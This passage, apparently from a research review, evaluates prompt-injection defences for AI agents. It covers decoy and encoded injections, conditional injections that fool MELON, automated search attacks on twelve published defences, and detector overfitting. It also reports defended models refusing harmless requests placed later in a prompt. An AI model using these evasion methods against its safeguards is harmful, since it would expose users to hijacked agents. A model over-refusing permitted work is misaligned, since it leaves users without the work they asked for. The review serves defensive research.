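PromptArmor's published ASR on all of AgentDojo was 0.47%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the gap between it and the Sanitizer to how the filters work. PromptArmor has to identify the exact passage to delete, so it may remove a decoy and leave the real instruction behind. The Sanitizer rewrites the whole text, which they think makes it less dependent on obvious warning signs.

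Decoys can still get an injection past the Sanitizer. In one attack, it removed a passage marked as an injection but kept another presented as a verified request from the user. In a separate experiment, the team hid AgentDojo's standard attack in an unusual character encoding. The Sanitizer flagged the encoding as suspicious, then decoded the attack into plain English and passed it to the agent.

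The Sanitizer does better overall, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the disguised attacks, which its own developers wrote. The adaptive attack was more successful against the Sanitizer, breaking 20% of the cases that had survived the earlier stages, compared with 12.5% for PromptArmor. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, since only the most resistant 28% of PromptArmor's cases were left by then. Still, they suggest that a few more rounds, or an attacker with no stake in the result, could push the Sanitizer's ASR well above 30%.

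Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that their attack "bypasses all existing defenses", which is far too broad. The experiment covered only an undefended agent and two closely related filters, on one of AgentDojo's four suites. It doesn't show, for example, how the attack would do against CaMeL, which doesn't depend on recognising an injection.

### Would the Sanitizer make a good common baseline?

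Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, test on AgentDojo-Revised and report the Sanitizer as a simple baseline. They also give guidelines for new benchmarks:

- Leave the agent's plan and choice of tools alone.
- Insert attacks without deleting information that the task needs.
- Check whether the agent achieved the user's goal, including the order of its steps and any partial success.
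- Report benign utility, utility under attack and ASR together.
- Include stronger attacks, among them attacks adapted to the defence.

There is a good case for using the Sanitizer as a common baseline. A researcher can add it to most agents in an afternoon, including agents that run on commercial models only the vendor can retrain. It also gives researchers a useful standard for judging more complicated defences.

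The team is proposing its own defence as the baseline, which is an obvious objection. This matters less than it would for a trained model or a commercial product, because the team published the prompt and anybody can rerun it. The objection is a better reason to distrust the team's comparisons than to reject the baseline, and the mixed results in the main table show why independent runs are necessary.

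No new defence can beat a baseline with an ASR of zero on AgentDojo's standard attacks, so researchers could only compare utility and cost. The Sanitizer is a much more informative baseline under the three-stage attack, where its 30% ASR leaves room for improvement. Researchers would also have to agree on the attack and on the model that runs the filter, because the same prompt can give different results on different models.

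The Sanitizer also slows the agent down. Each tool call needs an extra call to a language model, which has to write out the tool's entire output again. In runtime tests with GPT-4o and no attack, AgentDojo took 511 seconds without a defence and 1,697 seconds with the Sanitizer. Under attack, it took 5,918 seconds without a defence and 20,811 seconds with the Sanitizer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues emphasise that the Sanitizer was 2.5 times as fast as CaMeL on two suites under attack. Without an attack, it took only about 17% less time than CaMeL.

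They also report that the Sanitizer raised the models' median output from 271 to 723 tokens (short units of text) and halved the amount they read. The halving is hard to believe, because the filter has to read every tool output before the agent does.

Researchers have only partly adopted the proposal. Some 2026 papers, including *NetInjectBench*, a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, mention the Sanitizer as related work. Others still use AgentDojo's original set-up. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tests another filter for tool outputs against three of the attacks that came with AgentDojo. *Least-Privilege Auditing* compares its method with AgentDojo's four built-in defences and calls the tool filter a strong baseline. It reports an ASR of 2.0%, against the tool filter's 6.5%, but doesn't claim to have beaten it because the two utility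 measurements were of different kinds.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses a sanitiser as one part of a larger defence. Before the agent shares something or makes a payment, a separate program checks the destination against the user's request and the data returned by the tools. The check limits what an attacker can achieve if an injection gets past the sanitiser, and the sanitiser recovers some of the utility that the check alone would lose. Because an adaptive attacker can sometimes fool the sanitiser, this seems a more sensible role for it than serving as the whole defence.

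The best independent test of the Sanitizer so far concerns utility. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, adapted 89 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. They moved essential information from the user's request to a file or other place where the agent would come across it, next to an unrelated instruction. In one task, the user wants to recover data from a damaged database. The agent has to use a note saying that a log file is corrupted and that there are 11 records, but should ignore an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version.

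Mavali and colleagues tried six defences on three agents, including the Sanitizer and PromptArmor. All six made the agents less likely to follow the unrelated instruction, but generally also reduced the number of tasks completed. The clearest figures are for SIC, another filter that rewrites tool outputs. With GPT-5.4 mini, SIC cut the share of runs in which the agent followed the unrelated instruction from 65% to 3%. It also removed the useful note, so the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%.

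The unrelated instructions in this test were harmless, so ignoring them isn't the same as stopping an attack. But losing the useful note is a real loss, of a kind AgentDojo rarely measures. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with tasks that change as the agent works, also suggests that AgentDojo misses this problem. Without a defence, GPT-4o kept about 50% utility under attack on both benchmarks, but every defence tested on GPT-4o lost utility sharply on AgentDyn, mostly by blocking too much. A shared baseline tested only on AgentDojo-Revised would therefore still favour filters that delete more than they should.

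## Twelve published defences attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported new attacks on twelve published defences. The developers of most defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had led earlier re-evaluations of image defences, were among the 14 authors.

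The others came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several smaller organisations. They included Chawin Sitawarin, who had co-written StruQ, one of the twelve defences, and Sander Schulhoff, who had written the guide to prompt sandwiching that the paper cites. Nasr and colleagues later published the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

They sorted the defences into four groups:

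- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's prompt after the untrusted text) and RPO
- **Training:** StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers
- **Detectors:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor
- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel and MELON

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the new attacks beat them in 96% to 100% of cases. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection.

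### Two earlier re-evaluations

Two smaller studies had already given reason to doubt the published scores. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences, with an attack success rate above 50% against each. They used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Their attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and used gradients to find a short string that made the model likely to start the attacker's tool call.

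Different defences needed different versions of this search. Against a detector, for example, the string also had to avoid being flagged. The Protect AI detector flagged 61% of ordinary injections, but only 1% of those optimised against the Vicuna agent and 10% of those optimised against the Llama agent. Another defence blocked text that looked like gibberish. On Vicuna, strings optimised to pass this filter succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 24% for strings optimised without regard to it.

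Zhan and colleagues emphasise that their adaptive attacks succeeded more often than attacks had before any defence was in place. But the earlier attacks, which succeeded 56% of the time against Vicuna and 9% against Llama, were ordinary injections, so the increase reflects a stronger attack as well as weak defences. They also didn't measure how much the defences reduced utility.

In May 2025, Jia and colleagues retested five newer defences. They objected that the security tests of StruQ and SecAlign had mostly used one injected instruction, which asked the model to print a fixed word. Their own tests combined many user tasks with many injected tasks. One benchmark had 4,900 combinations drawn from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and another had 1,000 drawn from exam questions. The attack scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model completed the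 injected task on the first benchmark.

| Model | Handwritten attack | Gradient attack | Gradient attack adapted to the defence | Score on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| With StruQ | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| With SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The developers had reported 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign against gradient attacks. They had also claimed that their defences preserved utility, but both defended models did worse on clean tasks. The new gradient results are less precise than they look in the table, because Jia and colleagues ran these compute-heavy attacks on only 50 combinations. On 25 combinations of exam questions, the adapted attack scored 0.88 against SecAlign.

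Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. Jia and colleagues also adapted the handwritten attack to the way StruQ and SecAlign separate instructions from data, but its score against SecAlign fell from 0.06 to 0.04, perhaps because the adapted text was about twice as long.

The other three defences also had problems. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritise its developer's and user's instructions, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks against the handwritten attack. PromptGuard wrongly flagged 89% of clean texts on the first benchmark. Attention Tracker, a detector that looks for shifts in the model's attention, had a perfect AUC on the exam questions but missed 69% of the contaminated texts. Even the weakest adaptive attack raised its miss rate to between 66% and 100%.

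Five of the six authors had also developed Data Sentinel but didn't include it in this study. Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel five months later.

### How the attacks work

Nasr and colleagues used existing methods, and all of their attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes one or more candidate injections.
2. **Score.** The attacker tries them on the defended system and rates how close each one came to the goal.
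3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. **Update.** The attacker uses the results to change the candidates, or the method of writing them, and starts again.

The gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to propose changes. Nasr and colleagues consider this approach unreliable for text and used it only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes the candidates and is trained on their scores. This attack had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test sample.

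The search attack keeps a pool of candidates and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write eight variations at a time, with a limit of 800 queries per case. A separate model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, and Gemini also receives the defended agent's response. This feedback guides the search while every attempt is failing, when a record of success or failure would provide almost no information. People can follow the same four steps by hand.

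A program can also learn to raise its score without achieving the goal. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This raised the score but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

They also found that early failures could be misleading. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's first proposals all failed, but midway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them.

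### Results on AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, Travel and Workspace suites. They left out Banking because they considered it less realistic. The table gives the results for two of their four models. "Standard attack" is the important-message attack that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, benign utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
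|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

In the paper's summary, ASR for the prompting group rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% appears to come from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model that already resists the standard attack. On Gemini, the standard attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it. Comparing the defended and undefended models would have shown how small this benefit was, without any adaptive attack. The same is true of prompt sandwiching, PromptGuard and Model Armor, which lowered the ASR of the standard attack by nine points at most.

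PIGuard and MELON stopped the standard attack, so only the search exposed their weaknesses. The search attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which made evasion easier. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it nearly halved benign utility. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay resistant if it were tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. They still think detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

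The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. With 80 cases, the 28-point gap is too large to be sampling error alone. However, the search's results vary a lot between runs, and the researchers ran it only once per case. They expect several runs would achieve a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini as well.

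Most of the increase in ASR comes from the stronger attack, since ASR also rose sharply for the undefended models. This makes the difference between a defended and an undefended model more informative than the increase from one attack to the other. MELON's advantage on Gemini was 30 points against the standard attack and 11 points against the search.

### Meta SecAlign and its developers' response

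In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) train Llama 3.3 70B to ignore instructions in untrusted text. They start with an exercise that has an instruction and some data, and hide an unrelated instruction in the data. Before this training, the model writes one answer to the original exercise and another to the hidden instruction. They then train it to prefer the first answer.

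The earlier SecAlign method usually put the hidden instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this could teach a model to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the agent returned an empty answer. Moving about half of the hidden instructions to the beginning of the data raised benign utility on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%.

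Meta SecAlign had an ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% on their 80 cases with the standard attack and 96% with the search. The search succeeded every time against undefended Llama. Training raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 14 to 37, which is still very few.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on a fixed set of attacks. Adversarial training had worked for image classifiers because developers searched for new attacks throughout training. StruQ, by contrast, was trained on examples prepared in advance, and the reinforcement-learning attack beat it in every case tested, usually by imitating a message from the system.

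In a 2026 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues accept the criticism. They write that prompt injection is not solved and that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks", citing Nasr and colleagues. Their own gradient attack on instruction-following tasks had an ASR of 47.1% against Meta SecAlign and 98.1% against the undefended model. The defence lowers the ASR substantially, but 47.1% is still far above the 1.9% on AgentDojo.

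David Wagner, one of the developers of Meta SecAlign, helped break image defences in 2017 and 2018, so unfamiliarity with the lessons of image research can't fully explain Meta SecAlign's weakness.

### The assumptions behind Data Sentinel and MELON

Data Sentinel checks suspect text by asking a second model to repeat a secret string despite the text that follows. Its developers trained this model against simulated attackers to make it especially easy to distract, and reported that the check missed almost no attacks.

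The design assumes that any text able to divert the main model will also stop the second model from repeating the string. Nasr and colleagues tested this with two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether it is spam. The user asked for one, and the attacker tried to make the main model do the other. The reinforcement-learning attack learned to write text that redefined the user's task without openly telling the model to abandon it. The second model still repeated its string, while the main model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. Keeping the string secret gave no protection, because the attacker didn't need to know it.

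MELON looks for tool calls that the user's request can't explain. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to answer the florist's email, which contains an instruction to forward her bank statements:

1. The agent works on Maria's request, and MELON records its tool calls.
2. MELON runs the agent again on the same tool outputs, but replaces Maria's request with a harmless one to summarise them.
3. If the agent tries to forward the statements in both runs, Maria's request can't be the reason. MELON concludes that the instruction came from the email and flags it.

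This works only if the injection has the same effect in both runs. An injection can be conditional, diverting the agent when Maria's real request is present and doing nothing during the summary. The search found enough conditional injections by chance to reach an ASR of 76% on Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker also had MELON's paper and code, it quickly discovered the idea of making injections conditional and reached 95%. AgentDojo's standard attack is not conditional, so it could not have exposed this weakness.

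### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. They knew the user's task and the attacker's goal, but nobody told them whether a defence was present. Shorter successful injections earned more points, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked.

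People and the search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%, using up to 800 queries on each. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination while the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

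These results suggest that an expert and the program were about equally good in 2025, and that a crowd was much better than either. Some of the crowd's advantage probably came from having many independent starts, which a program could also have. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the comparison may no longer hold.

Most submissions failed. On one pair of tasks, MELON cut the share that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another pair, the share that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Spotlighting may not have made the model weaker, since these percentages also depend on who kept submitting and how often. A defence can block most attempts and still be broken when many people attack it, as MELON was.

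### Why the results don't rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures do not rank the defences. The field has no unified evaluation, so they generally used each defence's own. StruQ's test, for example, measures whether the attacker can make a model print a chosen phrase, while Meta SecAlign's measures whether an agent carries out a harmful task. A score of 100% on the first can't be compared with 96% on the second.

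Even the AgentDojo results are a poor basis for ranking, because the attacker received different feedback from different defences. *AgentSecBench* (2026) instead gives every defence the same tasks with the same injections, on the grounds that a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack. But it leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns. Its scores are easier to compare than those of Nasr and colleagues, but less informative about a determined attacker.

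A later retest shows how much the figures depend on the set-up. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful static attack on each defence had an average ASR of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. ASR against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign was at most 50%, well below the results Nasr and colleagues obtained with other models and attacks.

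The increase from 21.7% to 41.8% is also hard to interpret. He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which were chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases.

The twelve defences include no system-level defence. Nasr and colleagues skipped CaMeL and similar designs because these fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. That explanation is reasonable, although five of the researchers had helped to develop CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and reduce utility, and they recommend testing them on tasks where the agent's plan must depend on what it reads. The word "defenses" in the paper's title therefore shouldn't be read as including these designs.

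They also warn against treating their attacks as a benchmark to beat, since a defence can withstand one search program without being robust. Image researchers had already seen this with AutoAttack.

The search is nevertheless becoming a standard test. He and colleagues used a version of it, with Nasr and colleagues' default settings, to find weaknesses in older defences. They then trained their own defence, RETA, to check whether each action follows from the user's task, and tested it with six adaptive attacks. Every attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. If they used 40 cases per attack, as in their retest, those averages correspond to seven and nine successes in 240 attempts. The result is promising, but RETA's developers chose and ran the attacks themselves, so it can't be compared fairly with the twelve until outsiders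 have attacked it.

### Was the attacker unrealistically strong?

The florist can't watch Maria's assistant reason or read a detector's confidence score, and can't send 800 versions of the same newsletter without somebody noticing. On this view, the new attacks prove only that a defence fails under conditions no real attacker has.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computation it takes to break them. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. A defence can legitimately rely on an attack needing too much computation to be practical, as encryption does, but an attack that takes a cluster of ordinary processors a day is still practical.

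The attacks also needed fewer queries than the objection implies. For each combination of model and defence on AgentDojo, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. Those medians exclude failed searches. Some developers now allow a similar number of queries in their own tests. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives the attacker 200 attempts per case, a description of the defence and information about which tool calls it blocked, but no access to the model's internals.

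An attacker's knowledge of the defence should be considered separately from the use of feedback. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls an attacker who knows the defence "defense-adaptive" and one who keeps revising an attack "iterative-adaptive". MELON's results show that knowing the defence's design can matter, although the search usually succeeded without that knowledge.

Feedback is harder for a real attacker to get, but the florist could open an account with the same assistant and practise there. The attack would then have to work on Maria's account, with her messages and her requests. Nasr and colleagues optimised their injections separately for each case, so they didn't measure how often an attack practised on one account would work on another. The American and British institutes' attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on tasks that its designers had held back, which suggests that practice can carry over.

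An attacker may not need much feedback. *CoER* (2026) tested a language model trained to write injections, allowing it at most three attempts per case against an undefended model. Its ASR was 38.75% with full feedback and 29.57%, about three-quarters as high, with none. However, the attacking model had already learned from earlier attacks during its training.

The number of attempts can make a larger difference. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 13% when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% at the largest budget. That difference matters to a company that can detect and block repeated attempts, so developers should report ASR at several budgets instead of one.

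The 96% for Meta SecAlign measures how often an attacker with many tries eventually finds a successful injection. For Maria, the chance that a single malicious email succeeds may be much lower.

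## Detectors and trained defences on data they had not seen

A defence that fails after a hundred tailored attempts hasn't necessarily overfitted a benchmark. It may stop any injection of ordinary strength, including ones that nobody has written yet, and still lose to a patient attacker. The twelve re-attacked defences can't separate these two faults, because the new attacks were both unfamiliar and much stronger than the old ones. An invented example shows the difference:

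| Defence | ASR, benchmark's attacks | ASR, new attacks of similar strength | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 85% |
| B | 2% | 40% | 85% |

Both defences can get the same score, and both fail against the same determined attacker, but only B has overfitted. B would also fail to protect Maria from a florist who had never heard of it. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers commonly test defences on the same fixed set of known prompts, which hides both overfitting and weakness against determined attackers. To find overfitting in particular, a researcher has to keep the strength of the attacks roughly constant and change only whether the defence has seen data of that kind.

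### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for detectors. An ordinary test mixes all the data before splitting it. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, a researcher divides the mixture into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Texts from every source then appear on both sides of the split. Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits the data by source instead:

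1. Fomin collected 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless texts. Two of them used the same password-guarding task, so Fomin merged them, which left 17.
2. Fomin trained a detector on 16 of these and tested it on the remaining one.
3. Fomin repeated this until each dataset had been the missing one, then pooled the results.

The detector was a simple linear classifier that read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, so the share of pairs in which it ranked a harmless text above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of that rise may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained detectors, which don't necessarily score texts on the same scale.

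The gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points on all four models Fomin tested in full, and it was largest on the two smallest models. Cross-validation had given all four an AUC above 0.99, and it did not show how unevenly the detectors would fail on unseen data. When the InjecAgent dataset was left out of training, the detector built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks, while the one built on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

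### Whether the missing datasets were simply harder

Recht and colleagues found that most of the drop in accuracy on their new ImageNet pictures came from the pictures being slightly harder, so difficulty could also explain the results here. Six of the datasets come with their own test samples, which let Fomin check this by comparing the detector's accuracy on each source with and without training on other texts from that source.

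| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

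A detector trained on other Mosscap texts scores 99.5% on Mosscap, so the dataset isn't inherently difficult. The two columns use different samples from each source, but sampling is unlikely to explain gaps of 17 to 25 points on thousands of texts.

This comparison is less convincing if the datasets apply different labels. If Jayavibhav's compilers called some texts malicious that others would call harmless, a detector could learn that convention only from Jayavibhav. Leaving the dataset out would then lower accuracy even if the detector recognised attacks well. The detector also wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron's emails when it had not trained on any, and only 0.8% when it had. Different labelling can hardly explain that gap, since all of Enron is ordinary email and nobody would label a sixth of it as attacks. The cause is probably that two of the other datasets contain emails, nearly all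 with injections, so without Enron the detector had few harmless emails to learn from.

Part of the gap could also come from attack types missing from the training data. Mosscap supplies almost all the password-extraction attempts, so leaving it out removes nearly every example of that type. Failing on an unfamiliar type is a weaker sign of overfitting than failing on a new collection of a familiar one. Fomin tested this by leaving out entire categories. For indirect prompt injection, accuracy was 62.3% when the detector had trained on the other indirect-injection datasets and 61.6% when it had trained on none. Training on the other datasets therefore barely helped, although they contained the same general type of attack.

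Duplicates don't explain the gap either. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts had an exact copy in another dataset, but all the duplicated texts were harmless. Removing them would probably widen the gap, because a left-out dataset is easier to classify when the training data contains copies of its texts.

### What the detectors had learned instead

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can label their texts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A second classifier, trained on the same activations to identify each text's source dataset, was right 89.1% of the time.

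Recognising which dataset a text came from can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless text, where the source doesn't determine whether a text is an attack. The detector must also have relied on patterns within each dataset that didn't hold elsewhere.

To look for such patterns, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can more easily interpret. Each feature has a weight in the detector, which can change when a dataset is missing from the training data. Fomin measured how much of the weight survives in the worst case:

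retention = the lowest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

One feature that seemed to distinguish attacks well kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention, the fraction of its weight that it kept, was below 0.5. Among the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma 3 27B. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7.

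Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because the detector could rely on other features instead. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had practically no effect. The signals for "this text comes from Mosscap" and "this text is an attack" therefore seem to overlap, so deleting one damages the other. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and the best gained 0.7 points.

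### Detectors people already use

Fomin also ran five ready-made detectors on the collection. The bottom row shows results for Fomin's own detector, tested only on datasets it had not seen and set to a strict threshold. The ProtectAI and Deepset figures come from a separate test with a slightly different grouping of the attacks.

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
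|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 7.1% | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI | 8.0% | 73.6% | 4.2% |
| Deepset | over 99.9% | 96.6% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's detector | 53.1% | 59.5% | 3.7% |

Deepset's detector catches nearly all attacks because it flags nearly all inputs. The others miss most indirect injections, so an agent that relies on them is poorly protected. But these figures don't prove that the products overfitted, because Fomin didn't retrain them with and without particular datasets, and LlamaGuard is mainly meant to catch harmful requests, on which it scored 97.4%.

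Tuning the language-model judge's prompt can change its results a lot. In a separate test of four prompts, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections and flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of harmless texts, depending on the prompt.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Overfitting can also show up when there is no attack. If a defence has learned that attacks usually come late in a prompt, it may reject whatever comes late. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for such shortcuts in StruQ and SecAlign on two open models, and in five detectors. They used only harmless text, so the results don't depend on how strong an attacker is.

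In the abstract of their ACL 2026 conference version, Li and colleagues report three main results. The rejection rate for harmless tasks placed late in a prompt rose from below 10% to as much as 90%. A single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. Accuracy on unfamiliar topics fell by up to 40%. The evidence for the first result is much stronger than for the other two.

For the position test, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked the model to answer both. The questions came from the same exam and the researchers paired them at random, so neither place should have received harder ones. They counted a question as refused if they could find no valid answer to it. These are the results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects:

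| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The headline 90% refusal rate comes from Llama 3 with StruQ. In that test, the second question was in the part of the prompt reserved for untrusted data, where StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model refused the question because it came second or because of the field it was in. The test on Mistral with SecAlign is cleaner because both questions were in the same trusted instruction, and the model still refused 89.6% of the second ones.

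The undefended rows have a problem too, since those models apparently received each question on its own. Li and colleagues partly addressed this with a further test on Mistral, in which each prompt contained five questions. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's answers dropped off sharply from the second question. With a defence like this, Maria's assistant could answer the first of two requests and silently drop the other.

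The test for trigger words was less well controlled. The design calls for three versions of the same harmless prompt: the original, one with a word common in attacks, such as "override", and one with an unrelated technical term of similar length. If only the second version raises refusals, the word must be responsible. Li and colleagues report this result but give no figures for the technical terms. Their main comparison is between 113 prompts with three trigger words each and nearly 4,000 different harmless prompts. The 50% figure comes from one detector, LakeraGuard, which flagged 58.5% of the prompts with trigger words and 9.1% of the others.

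A better comparison keeps the 113 prompts and removes the trigger words:

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words clearly affect ProtectAI's detector, but they account for only about 11 of LakeraGuard's 49 points. The other 38 or so must come from other differences between the two groups of prompts, so the rival explanation mostly holds in this test.

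The topic test doesn't isolate the effect of topic. Its design requires harmless questions on topics that the defence's training data covered and on topics it didn't, but Li and colleagues ran only the second kind. They averaged accuracy over three sets of exam questions and found losses of up to 18.8 points, and the table shows no drop of 40 points. They say they asked each question on its own, but three of the four averages for defended models are within a tenth of a point of the averages from the two-question prompts. The topic effect may therefore be largely the position effect counted again.

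### More attacks, less protection

Developers often train a model on attacks that an automated program has found. OpenAI says that human red-teaming can't supply enough attacks, or enough variety, for this purpose. The *PIPETTE* study of November 2026 suggests that the program with the most successes may not provide the best training.

The PIPETTE team compared two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each trains a language model to write injections and rewards it when an injection works. The team ran both on 560 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDyn, with Qwen3-4B as the target. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the combinations. RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and succeeded on 33.39%.

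The team then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases. They used one static attack and two adaptive searches, none of which had supplied training data, and took the highest of the three ASRs as the worst case. The worst-case ASR was 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks hijacked) for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% (11 of 40) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. Both copies faced the same tasks and search methods, so a harder test can't explain the difference.

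The team repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct runs instead of learning from rewards.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Hijacked after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
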